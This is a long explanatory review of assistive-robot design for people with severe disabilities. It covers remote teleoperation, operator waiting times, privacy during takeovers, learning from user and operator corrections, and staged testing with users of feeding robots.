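People with severe disabilities can operate a robot remotely. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*, Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023) had 10 people with motor impairments and 13 without steer a Stretch robot around a kitchen through a web browser, from their homes in different parts of the United States. One participant, paralyzed in the arms and legs, used switches built into a headrest.

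All participants completed every task at least once in a 90-minute session that included video lessons. In the longest task, they drove to a stove, picked up a piece of trash and dropped it in a recycling bin. With the standard settings, the participants with impairments made no errors (such as missed grasps or drops), while the others averaged about one error for every two attempts. With settings they chose themselves, both groups averaged about one error for every three attempts. The groups are too small to show which was better, but the users were clearly capable operators. Henry Evans has done the same at home with a head-worn sensor.

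Relatives may need different controls for different jobs. For *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to play a caregiver checking on someone in a model apartment. The participants used a mouse and keyboard to drive a telepresence robot, essentially a video screen on wheels. In the less automated version, they steered the robot themselves, and its only automatic action was to slow down near obstacles. In the more automated version, they clicked on a map and the robot navigated there itself, but they could still switch to steering.

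More automation improved performance on the simpler task, but less automation was better on the more complex one. The same was true of workload and of how well people understood what was happening around the robot. A caregiver should therefore be able to send the robot to the kitchen with one click and then steer it around the chairs by hand. The study covered only driving, and another robot stood in for the resident, so it doesn't show how well relatives would operate a robot arm near a person.

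When the remote operator is a professional, familiarity matters as well as skill. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, trust in outside operators raised people's expected sense of agency. Having the same few operators answer each user's calls would help, partly because they could learn to understand her speech.

### Cameras, controls and training

The operator's controls affect accuracy as much as speed. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) tested four interfaces with 12 experts, six from bomb disposal and six who had operated robots for MIT's team in a disaster-response competition. They controlled a two-armed robot that they could see only on a screen. The hardest task was to open a cabinet, reach inside and press a button.

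| Interface | Speed | Accuracy and effort |
|---|---|---|
| The operator moves a small copy of the robot's arms and watches four camera pictures | Fast | Moved the target object by accident most often |
| The same, with a three-dimensional view added | Slower than without the view | No significant gain in accuracy |
| The operator drags virtual hands to a goal, watches a preview and approves it | Slowest | Less physical effort than moving the copied arms |
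| Software suggests each movement, and the operator approves or changes it | About as fast as moving the copied arms | Fewest collisions with the target and lowest workload |

The four cameras were on the robot's wrists, base and head. Operators said the three-dimensional view was informative but awkward to adjust while holding the copied arms. On an assistive robot, the software could choose the view automatically, for example by showing the gripper's camera during a grasp and an overhead camera during driving.

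Suggested movements seem the best choice where available. In this study, the researchers had taught the software the tasks beforehand, but it is less likely to have been taught how to handle a bottle under a table, so operators also need to practice steering without suggestions.

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues had participants train, with no time limit, until they could complete a practice task without errors and felt comfortable. Participants were faster on their second attempt at a task, but practice with one interface didn't make them faster with the next. An operator who serves several kinds of robot therefore needs practice on each, and more practice after a major change to the controls.

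### Delay and lost connections

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues note that direct teleoperation gets worse and less stable as delay increases. Some delay is present even without a slow network. Their robot sent 15 pictures a second and received 10 commands a second, so a picture could be 0.07 seconds old and a command could wait 0.1 seconds. If a home connection adds a 0.3-second round trip, the total approaches half a second. An arm moving at 10 cm per second covers almost 5 cm in that time, but at 3 cm per second it covers only 1.4 cm.

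Approving whole movements avoids much of this problem, because the robot controls the motion and the operator doesn't have to react to every picture. This works well for a bottle lying still but is riskier near a face, because the user may turn her head after the operator approves the movement.

If the connection drops altogether, the robot may keep moving, depending on how its control buttons work. In Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak's interface, one setting moves the robot for two seconds per click, another moves it for as long as the operator holds the button, and a third moves it until the operator clicks again. In the last two settings, the robot stops when it receives a stop message. If that message never arrives, it keeps moving unless it also has a time limit. Most participants preferred to hold the button, so a product should offer that setting with a time limit.

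If the connection fails, Pagliara and colleagues' bolting arm continues to follow the last command it received, which keeps it stable. An assistive arm shouldn't complete that last movement, because the target could be a position at the user's lips. When the connection returns, the operator needs an up-to-date view and has to realign the controller. The user should also be told about the interruption, because from her bed she can't tell whether the arm has lost its operator or the operator is thinking.

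### How long the user waits

How many robots one operator can serve depends on how often they fail and how long each takeover lasts. Suppose each user makes 40 requests in a 12-hour day, 5% of them need an operator, and a takeover takes 10 minutes on average. Each user then needs two takeovers a day, or 20 minutes of an operator's time. A standard formula from the mathematics of waiting lines gives the average wait for an answer:

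wait = T × b / (1 − b)

Here T is the average length of a takeover and b is the share of the time that the operator is busy.

| Users per operator | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 3.3 minutes |
| 18 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 75% | 30 minutes |

With three times as many users, the average wait is nine times as long. Waits also vary widely among callers. With 18 users, half get an answer at once and the other half wait 20 minutes on average. The formula assumes calls arrive at random, but many would come at mealtimes, when waits would be longer.

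Sharing two operators among 36 users cuts the average wait from 10 minutes to 3.3, because a caller waits only when both are busy. But each user then deals with more strangers. A service could let users choose between the first free operator and a familiar one, and show the expected wait for each.

A user can tolerate these waits when a bottle is on the floor, but not when the robot's arm is stuck in front of her face. Urgent calls like this should go to the front of the line, and the robot should back away without waiting for an answer. An operator also shouldn't steer two robots at once to shorten the line. When participants in Hasegawa and colleagues' study handled two in the same room, the robots sometimes collided.

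### What the operator may see and keep

A robot's cameras may show a remote operator things unrelated to the task, such as an unmade bed, a pill organizer or an open letter that the robot passes on its way to the kitchen. The safest default is to send only what the task requires. If the robot is fetching a bottle from the kitchen, it would send video only while it is in that room and keep the microphone off.

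Software can also blur people or black out parts of the picture. This hardly hinders the operator when the bottle is under a table, but an operator bringing a cup to the user's lips has to see her mouth. Missing video may also be one reason the operator in Liu and colleagues' experiment so often failed to get trash into a bin that the cameras didn't show.

A team can measure how much the blurring filter hinders operators by having them do the same task with and without it, and comparing drops, collisions and time. If a filter makes work near the face less safe, the team can either show the face or leave that part of the task to somebody in the room. The robot should blur the video before sending it out of the home, and should black out the picture if the blurring software fails.

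Yamamoto and colleagues reduced the need for continuous control by letting operators tap an object in the camera image. The robot then planned how to reach it. A robot with this function could send a single cropped photograph of the kitchen floor instead of live video of the home.

Remote help with washing, dressing and using the toilet needs stricter rules. The user can't see who is watching, or whether somebody else is standing behind the operator. She may accept only one named person, or nobody, and accepting remote help in the kitchen shouldn't count as accepting it in the bathroom. The robot should check that an acceptable helper is available before it starts. Otherwise, if it fails halfway through a wash, she could be left undressed and waiting.

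Visitors haven't agreed to be seen or heard by a remote operator, so the robot should announce the operator's arrival aloud and show a light for as long as the operator can see or hear. If a visitor objects, the user can postpone the takeover or have the robot turn its cameras away. A user who is lying flat or is in another room may not see the light, so she also needs an indicator on her own screen.

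The user must be able to end a session as easily as she allowed it. The video and sound should stop at once, even if the arm is still holding a cup. The robot's own software then has to put the cup down, or hold the arm still and call a caregiver if it can't. Without that fallback, she would have to let the operator keep watching her to get the cup away from her face.

Recording a remote takeover needs separate permission. For most purposes, a written log of who connected, when and why, and what they changed is enough. Developers can use recorded takeovers to train the robot, but a user who needs help to get a drink cannot easily refuse to be recorded, so she should get the same help whether or not she lets the company keep the video.

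### NEO, a home robot with operators behind it

The Californian company 1X has made remote operation part of a consumer product, the $20,000 humanoid robot NEO. The robot is meant for household chores and isn't aimed specifically at disabled people. The company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), explains that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through a chore it doesn't know, which gets the job done and helps the robot learn. According to The Jerusalem Post, chief executive Bernt Børnich has acknowledged that operators will do most of the work at first.

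In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reported that customers had reserved 10,000 NEO robots within five days of the launch. Most robots then leaving the factory went to the company's own staff for home testing, and 1X promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

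An operator can take over only with the owner's approval, and owners use an app to decide when this happens and what the operator should do, according to The Jerusalem Post. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that owners can end a task at any time and that NEO's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over. 1X has promised to blur faces and provide "no go" zones that the robot will not enter, according to The Robot Report. Børnich conceded that some risk of a security breach always remains.

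These features match several of the safeguards above, although these are the company's descriptions, not test results. They would suit a disabled user less well than an owner who wants the laundry folded. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators working in periods that the owner has scheduled, but a user who drops a bottle needs help within minutes. NEO also doesn't pick up hot things, so it couldn't bring a fresh cup of tea. A "no go" zone around the bedroom would protect the user's privacy, but it would also stop the robot from bringing the water to her bed.

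Many people are uneasy about letting the robot learn from their homes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of its WhatsApp followers on a robot that learns from data collected in their home. Of 870 respondents, 340 (39%) called it awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 (6%) were happy to let 1X train NEO that way. The largest group, 409 people, was unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Readers who choose to answer such a poll don't represent the public, and most of them presumably don't depend on a robot for basic needs such as drinking.

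Before the first session with a remote operator, a user should have written terms, as well as app settings, for who can watch the video, how long the company keeps it and whether she can have it deleted. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before NEO's launch, covers the company's website, orders and job applicants but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its operators or recordings of their sessions.

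## Using corrections to improve later behaviour

Most of the corrections and takeovers described so far help only once. If the user says "not so fast" over her tea today and the robot keeps no record, she has to say it again tomorrow, which is tiring for somebody with a weak voice. But a robot that learns from her correction can learn the wrong thing and repeat the mistake every day. The risk depends on which of four ways the robot uses the correction.

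| Use of "not so fast" | What the robot stores | How to reverse it | What a wrong generalization does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change this movement only | Nothing once the drink is over | It lapses by itself | Nothing, but she has to repeat herself |
| Remember a preference | A setting and where it applies, such as "tea: 2 cm per second near the mouth" | Delete or edit the entry | Iced tea arrives slowly too |
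| Write a rule | A condition and a result, such as "if a drink is hot, approach slowly" | Switch off the rule | A rule about "anything near her" also slows scratching and wiping |
| Retrain the model | New values for some of the model's internal numbers | Reload the earlier version | Movements that nobody corrected may change |

The user may have said "not so fast" because the tea was hot, the cup was full, she was still swallowing or she was tired that evening. The robot can't tell from her words which reason applied. If it concluded that she wants everything done at half speed, and she makes 40 three-minute requests a day, she would wait an extra two hours a day.

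The robot should therefore slow this approach at once and store nothing until she has finished drinking. It can then offer three choices on the screen: "this time only", "hot drinks" and "all drinks". If she doesn't answer, it should default to "this time only". BRIDGE remembers only the last exchange, so only the first row of the table applies to it. A robot that stores the preference should also keep the date and her exact words, so that she or her therapist can later see where the setting came from.

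A robot can misapply a preference if it stores only a position, such as "3 cm to the right", and not why the object belonged there. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people at a university corrected where a robot arm placed an object in a box. The robot stored each correction as a direction and distance from the other objects. The researchers then rearranged those objects and had the robot pack again. The stored corrections still worked for preferences about spacing. But when participants had used a voice command to group an object with a related one, the placement was significantly worse after the rearrangement.

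Preferences also have to be easy to change. The sandwich-making robot in *CarryOn* (2026) remembers preferences between conversations, and it followed revised preferences in 20 of 24 steps. This error rate is a nuisance when the change is minor, such as leaving out lettuce, but it is dangerous when the user can no longer swallow a food.

### Turning comments into rules

To turn a comment into a rule, the robot has to decide which other situations the comment applies to. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) uses a language model for this decision and grounds it in the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe a person's abilities, surroundings and habits.

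The user watches the robot do a task at its default settings and comments in her own words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives her comments and background, such as her diagnosis and wheelchair, and works through the task phase by phase. It first sorts her comments into the framework's categories. If she says that a robot on her left makes her feel unsafe, the model files this under her values and beliefs. It then writes a default setting, any exceptions and a reason for each.

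The same model turns these statements into three decision trees, which set the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announces what it is doing. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a setting. For the tea, the speed tree could contain two questions, whether the drink is hot and whether the cup is near her face, and set the speed to "slow" only if both answers are yes. Ordinary software can follow the trees, and a therapist can read them.

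Because a language model may answer differently each time, the system repeats the process ten times. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores the results and picks the best set of trees. It checks that each question tests one observable condition, that the branches are distinct and that every path ends in a valid setting. If no set is perfect, the system flags the results for human review. When the researchers planted faults in 360 sets of trees, the second model scored about 97% correctly. But it checks only the structure. A tree in which the question "Is the robot moving?" leads to the setting "slow" could get full marks, although it would slow every task.

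Ten adults with paralysis (average age 45) compared three ways of giving feedback. They watched videos of a Stretch 3 robot fetching things in a kitchen for a person, then rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

| Method | Average time | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings on a questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Low |
| Comparing pairs of settings | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 comparisons | Higher than for free comments on every scale |
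| Commenting freely by voice or text | 6 min 16 s | Less mental and physical demand than the questionnaire, slightly more effort and frustration |

Shankar and colleagues attribute the extra effort and frustration to one participant who was exhausted from having just compared pairs. Without that person, free comments scored better than the questionnaire on both scales. They call the reduction in workload compared with the older methods significant but give no p-values. With ten participants, the small differences from the questionnaire could be due to chance. Comparing every pair was also a weak baseline. For a robot with three settings, a short questionnaire may well be enough. Free comments become more attractive when there are too many settings to list.

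Three occupational therapists judged the finished trees to be safe and true to what the participants had said. Their ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of each other in 90% of cases. They criticized the misfiling of some comments and the lack of any adjustment over time, such as fewer announcements once the user is used to the robot. The participants also considered the settings appropriate and said they would use such a robot.

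Nobody has yet run these trees on a robot, though. A researcher steered the arm in the videos, and the task did not include feeding or handing over objects. A speed that looks comfortable on a screen may not feel comfortable when a real arm approaches. All ten participants could speak or type. The study is better evidence for collecting preferences through comments than for the safety of the resulting movements.

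### Training the part that gives the instructions

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, retrain part of the robot's software on what people say to it. Their system, YAY Robot, has two parts. One generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", from the camera images about every four seconds. The other turns that instruction into movements of the robot's two arms.

A person who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a correction, such as "move a bit to the left". The correction replaces the robot's own instruction, and the arms follow it. The system saves the correction with the camera images recorded from two seconds before the person spoke. Later, the researchers retrain only the part of the system that issues instructions, using the new corrections and the original data. That part can then issue the instruction to move left in a similar situation without anyone's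 help.

The researchers tested this on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 attempts per test. Before the corrections, the robot never packed all three objects into the bag. Live corrections raised success rates at the tasks' various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot's success rates without live corrections were 15 to 45 points higher than at the start.

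A robot like this can only learn to give instructions that its arms can already carry out. If the arms have never learned to respond to "slower", repeating it won't help. The part that issues instructions also sees only camera images. Hot tea can look much like cold tea, so in the tea example it might learn to slow down for every cup. The people who corrected YAY Robot had no robotics background, but they were the researchers' operators, not disabled users.

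Later work addresses the dependence on the arms' existing skills in two ways. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains the model that controls the robot's movements to accept many more kinds of command. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) leaves that model unchanged and learns which wording gets the best results from it. It also uses conformal prediction to avoid giving the robot unnecessary instructions in unfamiliar situations. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) points out that the original method needs specially collected data before even the first correction can help.

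### Updating shared control after every task

A user who steers by joystick also corrects the robot by pushing in a different direction from the one it has chosen. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ILSA, a system that uses these corrections to update the robot after every task. ILSA comes from the same Carnegie Mellon project as LAMS, which rearranges the joystick controls.

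ILSA computes each movement from the positions of the objects and the user's input. If the movement is within 60 degrees of the user's direction, the arm carries it out. Otherwise the arm pauses briefly, and if the user keeps pushing the same way, the arm moves that way.

Before training on a user's correction, ILSA replaces the detour with a straight line from where the arm began its mistaken movement to where the user finished correcting it. Otherwise, if the arm rose and hit a shelf and the user steered it down again, the model would learn to go up and then down. To avoid forgetting earlier skills, ILSA also keeps training on 50 simulated movements per task and updates only part of the model.

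Of twenty people who had never steered a robot, ten used ILSA and ten used a version that didn't learn. Over four attempts, the ILSA group's average time fell from 92 to 48 seconds for pouring cereal, and from 82 to 53 seconds for putting a pill bottle in a drawer. By the fourth attempt they were significantly faster than the other group, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The method would need two changes for users with motor impairments. A spasm that holds the joystick in one direction looks like a deliberate correction, so the user should be able to discard a recording before the robot learns from it. The robot would also need to check the straight line for collisions, because a line between two safe points beside the user's head could pass through their chin.

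### Learning from an operator's recoveries

When a remote operator recovers a dropped bottle, the recording can be used to train the robot to imitate the recovery, provided the user has separately agreed to this use. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the recording has to show who was in control at each moment, what the robot was about to do, what the operator did instead and why, and how the attempt ended. Without these details, a cup that the operator saved could be counted as the robot's success.

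The company Physical Intelligence combined such recordings with the robot's own attempts. In *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a second model estimates how close each attempt is to success, which helps the system label actions as good or bad. The system always labels the operator's corrections as good. On the hardest tasks, which included folding varied laundry and making espresso, the method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Corrections were only part of the reason, since the robot also improved at folding T-shirts without them.

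Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the large model unchanged and train a small add-on during use:

movement = large model's movement + add-on's correction

The add-on learns from the difference between what the operator did and what the large model would have done. It must not receive the large model's exact movement as input, because it can then cancel that movement out and has to learn the whole task from a few examples. In a simulated test, an add-on with this input did worse than no add-on.

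An add-on to the robot's large model, trained with two hours of human work, raised the success rate for plugging connectors into a power strip from 10% to 53% (from 3 to 16 of 30 attempts). Retraining the large model itself with the same amount of human work raised the rate to only 20%. An add-on also suits an assistive robot because a technician can switch it off without changing the rest of the system.

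Operators often move slowly when they make fine adjustments, and the robot can learn the slow pace along with the recovery. Guo and colleagues keep the operator's path but restore the large model's pace. In their simulated test, success was 95% with this step and 77.5% without it. When the robot is handling hot tea, however, the correction may be meant to slow it down, so the recording should include whether anyone asked for the slower pace.

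### What users can teach at home

Homes vary more than laboratories, so it makes sense to let residents teach the robot. But the usual way to teach it is to guide its arm by hand, which many users can't do. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues plan to have care providers teach two robot arms this way over three visits to a research house. On the last visit, the participants will choose their own tasks. The study has no results yet, and care providers may not teach the robot what the older adults they care for would want.

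A manufacturer can also pool what its robots learn in different homes. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) trains a shared model on the experience of a whole fleet, including occasional human interventions. This is useful for skills such as picking up a bottle, because one robot rarely encounters every kind of bottle. Personal preferences should not be pooled, or one user's wish to have tea served slowly could change how another user's robot serves it.

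### When the operator's habits outweigh the user's wishes

The user and the operator may teach the robot different things. An operator might always bring the cup from the right because the camera has a better view there, while the user wants it from the left because she can turn her head more easily that way.

A model trained on corrections can learn the operator's habits over the user's preferences, because the operator's corrections produce far more data. In the simulated recordings described below, a typical recovery lasted 16 seconds at 20 commands a second, which gives about 320 training examples, while a user's request such as "On my left, please" is a single sentence. If training also treats every operator correction as good, the model is unlikely to learn which side the user prefers.

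An operator who relays a user's preference to a robot can unintentionally change it. In one half of the study by Kotapati and colleagues, participants told an expert where to put the object. The robot stored the location where the expert finally released it, so any error in the expert's placement was recorded as part of the participant's preference.

A team can avoid much of this by letting operators teach technique, such as how to grip a wet bottle, and storing the user's settings for side, speed and distance separately. The software applies these settings after the model proposes a movement. If an operator's recovery contradicts a setting, the robot should ask the user before learning from it, because the operator may have had a good reason that applied only that day, such as a lamp in the way. Nothing the robot learns from the user or the operator should raise the fixed limits on speed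 and force or change what "stop" does.

### Errors that nobody corrected

A robot that learns from corrections learns only about the errors that somebody noticed. *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that similar systems generally rely on the operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in. Some treat a lack of intervention as approval. Guo and colleagues' add-on, for example, counts any movement as acceptable if the operator doesn't take over.

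Suppose a robot wipes a user's face 100 times, missing the right spot 20 times and pressing too hard another 20 times. The user notices and corrects 18 of the misses but only four of the hard presses, because she has little feeling in her cheek. The robot learns from these corrections, but it treats the other 16 hard presses as good examples. After training, its aim may be perfect while it still presses too hard as often as before. The number of corrections would fall from 22 to 4, which looks like a great improvement. The number would also fall if she were too tired to correct the robot.

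The robot should mark uncorrected movements as "unknown" unless a sensor or a person has confirmed them. A force sensor can detect hard presses. For things no sensor measures, the robot can occasionally choose a movement at random and ask the user about it, for example "Was that pressure right?" A therapist can also examine the user's skin, and this check doesn't depend on what the user felt.

### When the user's condition changes

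A preference can stop being right within a few months. ALS gets worse over time, so a drinking speed that was comfortable may become dangerous as swallowing weakens. MS symptoms can flare up and subside, so an old preference may become right again.

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates the second pattern. In its virtual households, a resident fell ill, recovered and fell ill again, and her belongings moved as her routine changed. The robot had to find them without knowing that she was ill. Some versions of the robot kept only notes that a language model rewrote every night, while others kept the full history of where the robot had seen each object.

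When the illness returned, the versions with the full history lost about half as much accuracy as they had the first time, while the versions with only notes lost about as much as before. Their notes recorded where the objects had gone, but none mentioned that the resident was ill. When the researchers told one version the cause, it later deleted that explanation from its notes in seven of eight runs.

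The test of the second illness is a good reason to keep the original corrections and not just a summary, although it covered only three simulated homes and searching for a glass is much simpler than feeding somebody. A record such as "slower with all drinks, during the flare-up in March" lets the robot offer the same settings when the user reports another flare-up. The robot shouldn't infer a relapse by itself and change how it feeds her. Preferences about food, force and speed near the face should have a review date, after which the robot asks whether they still apply.

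### Retesting and going back

An update can fix the corrected error but make other behaviour worse. To measure this, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, trained a robot model only on 2,320 recoveries that one person had recorded in a simulation. They then tested it both from the middle of a failure and from an ordinary start.

| Training | Recovered from a failure | Succeeded from an ordinary start |
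|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22% | 44% |
| Recoveries only | 52% | 14% |
| Recoveries and the original demonstrations | 45% | 28% |

After the update, the model was much better at recovering from failed attempts but much worse at ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues attribute part of this decline to the operator's slower commands, which left many attempts unfinished when time ran out. Tests of recovery alone would have missed the decline.

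After the tea correction, a retest should include cases that must stay the same.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Hot tea, close to her mouth | Slower than before |
| Cold water in the same cup | Same speed as before |
| Hot tea on its way from the kitchen | Same speed as before |
| Wiping her face | Same speed and force as before |
| "Stop" during each movement | The arm halts as quickly as before |

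A few attempts at each test will show whether the robot has become slow at everything, but not whether it drops cups slightly more often. A retrained model needs a longer list of tests, because any movement may have changed. The team should run these tests with an empty cup and nobody within the robot's reach before the user tries the new version.

Returning to a saved version is the safest way to reverse a bad update. Training a model to abandon a behavior can have side effects. In one set of simulated tasks in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), one such method raised the rate of physical incidents from 4% to 24%, although another reduced it to zero. If the robot stores preferences separately from the model, the user can go back to an earlier version without losing the preferences she has set since.

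## Testing the system with the people who will use it

Trials with an empty cup can show that an update hasn't made the arm faster or clumsier, but a team has to test with the people who will use the robot to find out whether a tired person with a weak voice can get a drink from it. The team should work up to these tests in stages. Each stage adds new ways to fail, such as a full mouth or a dim bedroom, while somebody still stands by to step in.

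| Stage | Who takes part | What it can reveal | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | Nobody within reach; recorded voices and a dummy head | Wrong commands, failed stops, too much force | The stop and the force limits have passed the planned number of trials |
| Laboratory | Team members and colleagues | Awkward timing, movements that feel worse than they look | They have finished whole meals without an unplanned contact |
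| Supervised sessions | Users, with a researcher at a second stop button | Misheard speech, fatigue, controls out of reach | Each user can stop and correct the arm |
| Ordinary places | Users in a cafeteria or office | Noise, conversation, unfamiliar food | Users solve most problems themselves |
| Home | One user and her caregivers | Lighting, beds, routines, setup time, wear | The team can answer the checklist at the end of this section |

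If the team changes the language model, the gripper or the stop path, it should repeat the bench tests, because the earlier results came from a robot without those changes.

### What each round added to VoicePilot

Padmanabha and colleagues developed three versions of VoicePilot, their speech interface for the Obi feeding arm, and each round of testing revealed problems that the previous round had not.

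For the first version, four lab members watched videos of the arm and suggested ways to ask for what they saw. The researchers ran the 48 phrasings through the language model. Sometimes the model's code scooped up food without bringing it to the mouth, or scraped the bowl clean and then delivered an empty spoon. When asked for several bites, the model left too little time to eat each one. The team merged functions that belong together and told the model to pause four seconds between bites.

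The second version let people change the speed and the size of the scoop. About 15 visitors to a disability awareness event in Pittsburgh tried it by having the robot feed M&Ms or cereal to a lab member. Many didn't know what they were allowed to say. The model also responded inconsistently to requests to go "a little faster". It might add 5 degrees per second, which people often didn't notice, or 20, which confused them.

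The third version replaced the continuous speed range with a scale from 0 to 5. The team also added an instruction video, a sheet of example commands, and sounds to indicate whether the robot had heard the user. They added spoken commands for pausing and stopping only in this version, after members of the public had already used the robot. A team should have these commands working before the public first uses a robot.

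Eleven adults aged 72 to 91, none of them disabled, then used this version for an hour each. When they asked for one quick scoop, only six said the robot had done it properly at the first attempt. Five people asked it to mix foods. It had no function for mixing, but the model managed this for two of them by scooping from one bowl after another. Several people had trouble getting the right amount of food. The arm had no camera to show how full the bowl was, so a better language model wouldn't have solved this problem.

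The participants gave the system an average of 73.0 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Individual scores ranged from 50 to 95, and with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 60 to 86. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long outdated, and a current one would probably get more requests right the first time. Users need instructions and a sign that the robot is listening, whichever model it uses.

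### Meals in a cafeteria, an office and a bedroom

The participants in that study could feed themselves. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati and colleagues worked with people who need help to eat. Five participants and one community researcher, a disabled member of the research team, chose their own meals and ate them with the robot in a campus cafeteria, an office or a conference room.

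The robot picked up food in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the person. The median bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The first participant had the slowest time, and the team sped the robot up by two thirds after that meal. Such changes between sessions are sensible, but they mean the participants didn't all test the same robot.

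The researchers also counted everything that didn't go to plan, 71 problems in all. Users resolved 47 of them themselves through the robot's app, and the researchers had to step in for the other 24. How often users needed help varied widely. One woman needed the researchers for 10 of her 12 problems, while one man needed them for only 3 of his 25. Usability grades ranged from F to A+. The F came from a man who already had his own way of feeding himself and thought the robot would be more useful to people who didn't.

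The community researcher, Jonathan Ko, then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. He is paralyzed from the neck down and alternates between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, so the robot, the plate and his head were rarely in the same places twice. The light also changed, and once reflections from his forehead confused the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on him.

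The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only five of the ten meals. Ko managed the others because he could change how much the robot did by itself at any moment, which is called variable autonomy. When the face detector was unreliable, he steered the fork himself because he didn't want it approaching his eyes automatically. This took many small movements until he found a better resting position for the arm. From there, he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button press. When the robot kept missing a piece of food, he let it move above the plate, paused it and steered the arm the rest of the way.

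Nanavati and colleagues admit they underestimated how often Ko would need manual and partly manual control. A choice between only automatic and manual would have served him poorly, since he often wanted the robot to do half of a movement. A team should therefore have both manual and partly manual control ready before the first home test, even if the automatic version works well in the laboratory.

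Home use also showed when the robot was worth using. Ko managed to eat in front of the television, with a caregiver, and while a caregiver did the laundry. He couldn't eat while working because he had to watch the robot and couldn't dictate text while chewing. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision". He still needed a caregiver on standby, and one of his caregivers said they would have no time to set up the robot on rushed mornings.

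Researchers set up the robot and cut the food before every meal, then stayed to monitor the software and take notes. Ko said that if they hadn't been waiting, he would have left the plate there all day and taken a bite every half hour while he worked. Their presence may therefore have made the robot seem less useful on working days than it is. Because they were there, it is also unclear whether he and his caregivers could have kept the robot running on their own.

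### FEAST and a request that changed too much

Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested FEAST, a robot whose behavior users can change in their own words. It feeds, holds a drink with a straw and brings a cloth to the mouth for wiping. To learn what people would want to change, the team first talked to 21 people who need help with meals and collected 46 kinds of request. By the team's count, FEAST can handle 36 of them.

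The language model, GPT-4o, can change listed settings, such as speed, within fixed ranges, and it can add a pause, a retreat or a wait for a gesture. It can't write new movements. A program checks each change before it takes effect, and the model then writes a short summary for the user.

Two community researchers, one with multiple sclerosis and one with a spinal cord injury, each had a practice meal at home and then ate three more with the robot. It picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. The researchers stepped in 18 times. Fifteen of those interventions concerned hardware or the web page, including four caused by one damaged marker on the cup handle and a network fault that kept blocking commands. Testing the language model or the arm alone would not have revealed these problems.

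One user asked to end each sip by pressing a button instead of nodding. GPT-4o applied the change to food and wiping as well. All the values were within their permitted ranges, so the program did not reject them, but the summary listed all three tools, which revealed the mistake. The user asked the robot several questions about its settings before specifying the signal they wanted for each tool. A team should test for this error by making one narrow request and then checking every setting that should not have changed. It should check the settings directly, because the model also writes the summary and can make mistakes in it.

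The same user had wanted the button because the software registered leaning forward to drink as a nod, so the robot took the straw away too soon. In other cases the robot failed to deliver a bite, didn't detect the failure, and went back to the plate with the food still on the fork. Users dealt with this by telling it to spear an empty part of the plate.

An occupational therapist who hadn't worked on FEAST then invented ten scenarios, adapted the robot to each, and preferred the adapted version every time. This is an encouraging sign that newcomers can learn the system easily. It is weaker evidence about everyday use, since the therapist was judging their own adjustments and doesn't need help to eat.

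### What to measure

The number of bites delivered is a poor measure of oversight, so a team also has to record how often the robot misunderstood, who noticed, and how much effort it took the user to correct each mistake.

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretations caught | Wrong interpretations that a check, a question or the user exposed before the arm moved | Counting only the ones the robot flagged |
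| Misinterpretations missed | Wrong interpretations that led to a movement; go through the recording with the user to learn what she meant | Treating her silence as agreement |
| Time to repair | From the start of the wrong movement until the task is back on course | Leaving out the time she needs to notice and speak |
| Unnecessary questions | Questions about easily undone actions when the robot's best guess was right | Including the confirmation before contact |
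| Takeovers | Number, waiting time, length, and whether the task was finished | Leaving out help from a researcher in the room |
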